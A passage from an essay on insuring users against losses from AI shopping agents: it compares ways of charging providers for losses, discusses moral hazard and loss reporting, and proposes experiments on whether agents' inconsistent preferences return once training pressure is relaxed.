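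| Provider pays 20% of all losses | $200,000 | The provider's share could still be ruinous without a cap |
| Premium rises by 50 cents for each dollar of past losses | $500,000 a month, after the next renewal | The provider has a reason to hide losses |
| Published loss rates, with full insurance | Nothing directly, but it may gain customers | Agents used in riskier markets look worse |

A premium based on past losses rewards even small improvements, but only after a delay. Past losses may also be a poor guide to a new model, so an insurer would need to retest the agent after a major update. There is a realistic danger that providers will hide losses. Jin points out that drivers leave many accidents unreported when they have a deductible or expect their premium to rise. A provider could similarly discourage claims by making refund forms tedious, so the insurer should estimate losses from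 purchase records as well as claims.

Insurers can also require safeguards directly. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* summarises legal scholars' argument that insurance can reduce moral hazard, and that government regulators usually have no information advantage and earn nothing extra for good results. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has a reason to learn what causes them, and could refuse to cover a provider whose spending monitor can't block a payment. However, it has no such reason to investigate losses its policy excludes.

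Publishing loss rates puts pressure on providers without making any user lose money. The rates should count losses before refunds, because an agent that loses $10 per $1,000 would otherwise look the same as one that loses $5 when users recover everything. They should also separate purchases in screened marketplaces from those on the open web. Otherwise, a provider could improve its figures just by keeping its agent away from unfamiliar shops.

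The best arrangement would probably refund the user quickly and in full, and charge the provider a capped share of every loss plus a premium based on past losses. Customers could then use published rates to reward the providers that improve.

### How to measure the effect

*What are the costs of learning?* reports an experiment on parasitic wasps that could serve as a template. The researchers bred wasps for learning ability for ten generations, then stopped selecting some and selected others only once every six or seven generations. They compared both groups with wasps never bred for learning, and by generation 36 the selected lines still differed from these controls.

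AI researchers could do the same with copies of one shopping model. They would train the copies in a mock market that exploits cyclic preferences until cycles became rare. Some copies would then continue in that market, some would return to it occasionally, and the rest would train only in a protected market. All of them would keep learning ordinary shopping tasks, and the researchers would count their cycles after each update. If cycles returned only in the protected group, relaxed selection would be the likely cause. If cycles stayed rare in every group, coherence probably has few drawbacks or comes with some other useful ability.

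Measuring moral hazard requires keeping the agent the same while varying users' protection. A provider could randomly offer some users full refunds and others partial ones, then compare how long each group spends on approval requests and how many bad purchases it rejects. To study risk compensation, the provider could randomly assign spending limits and record how many unfamiliar shops users let the agent try.

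To learn whether the pressure moves to providers, researchers would need company records from before and after a new reimbursement rule. The most useful records would show losses before refunds, who paid for them, and how much the provider spent on retraining the model compared with adding outside checks. Researchers would also have to test the model without those checks, because a good monitor can cut refunds to almost nothing while the agent's preferences stay as inconsistent as before.
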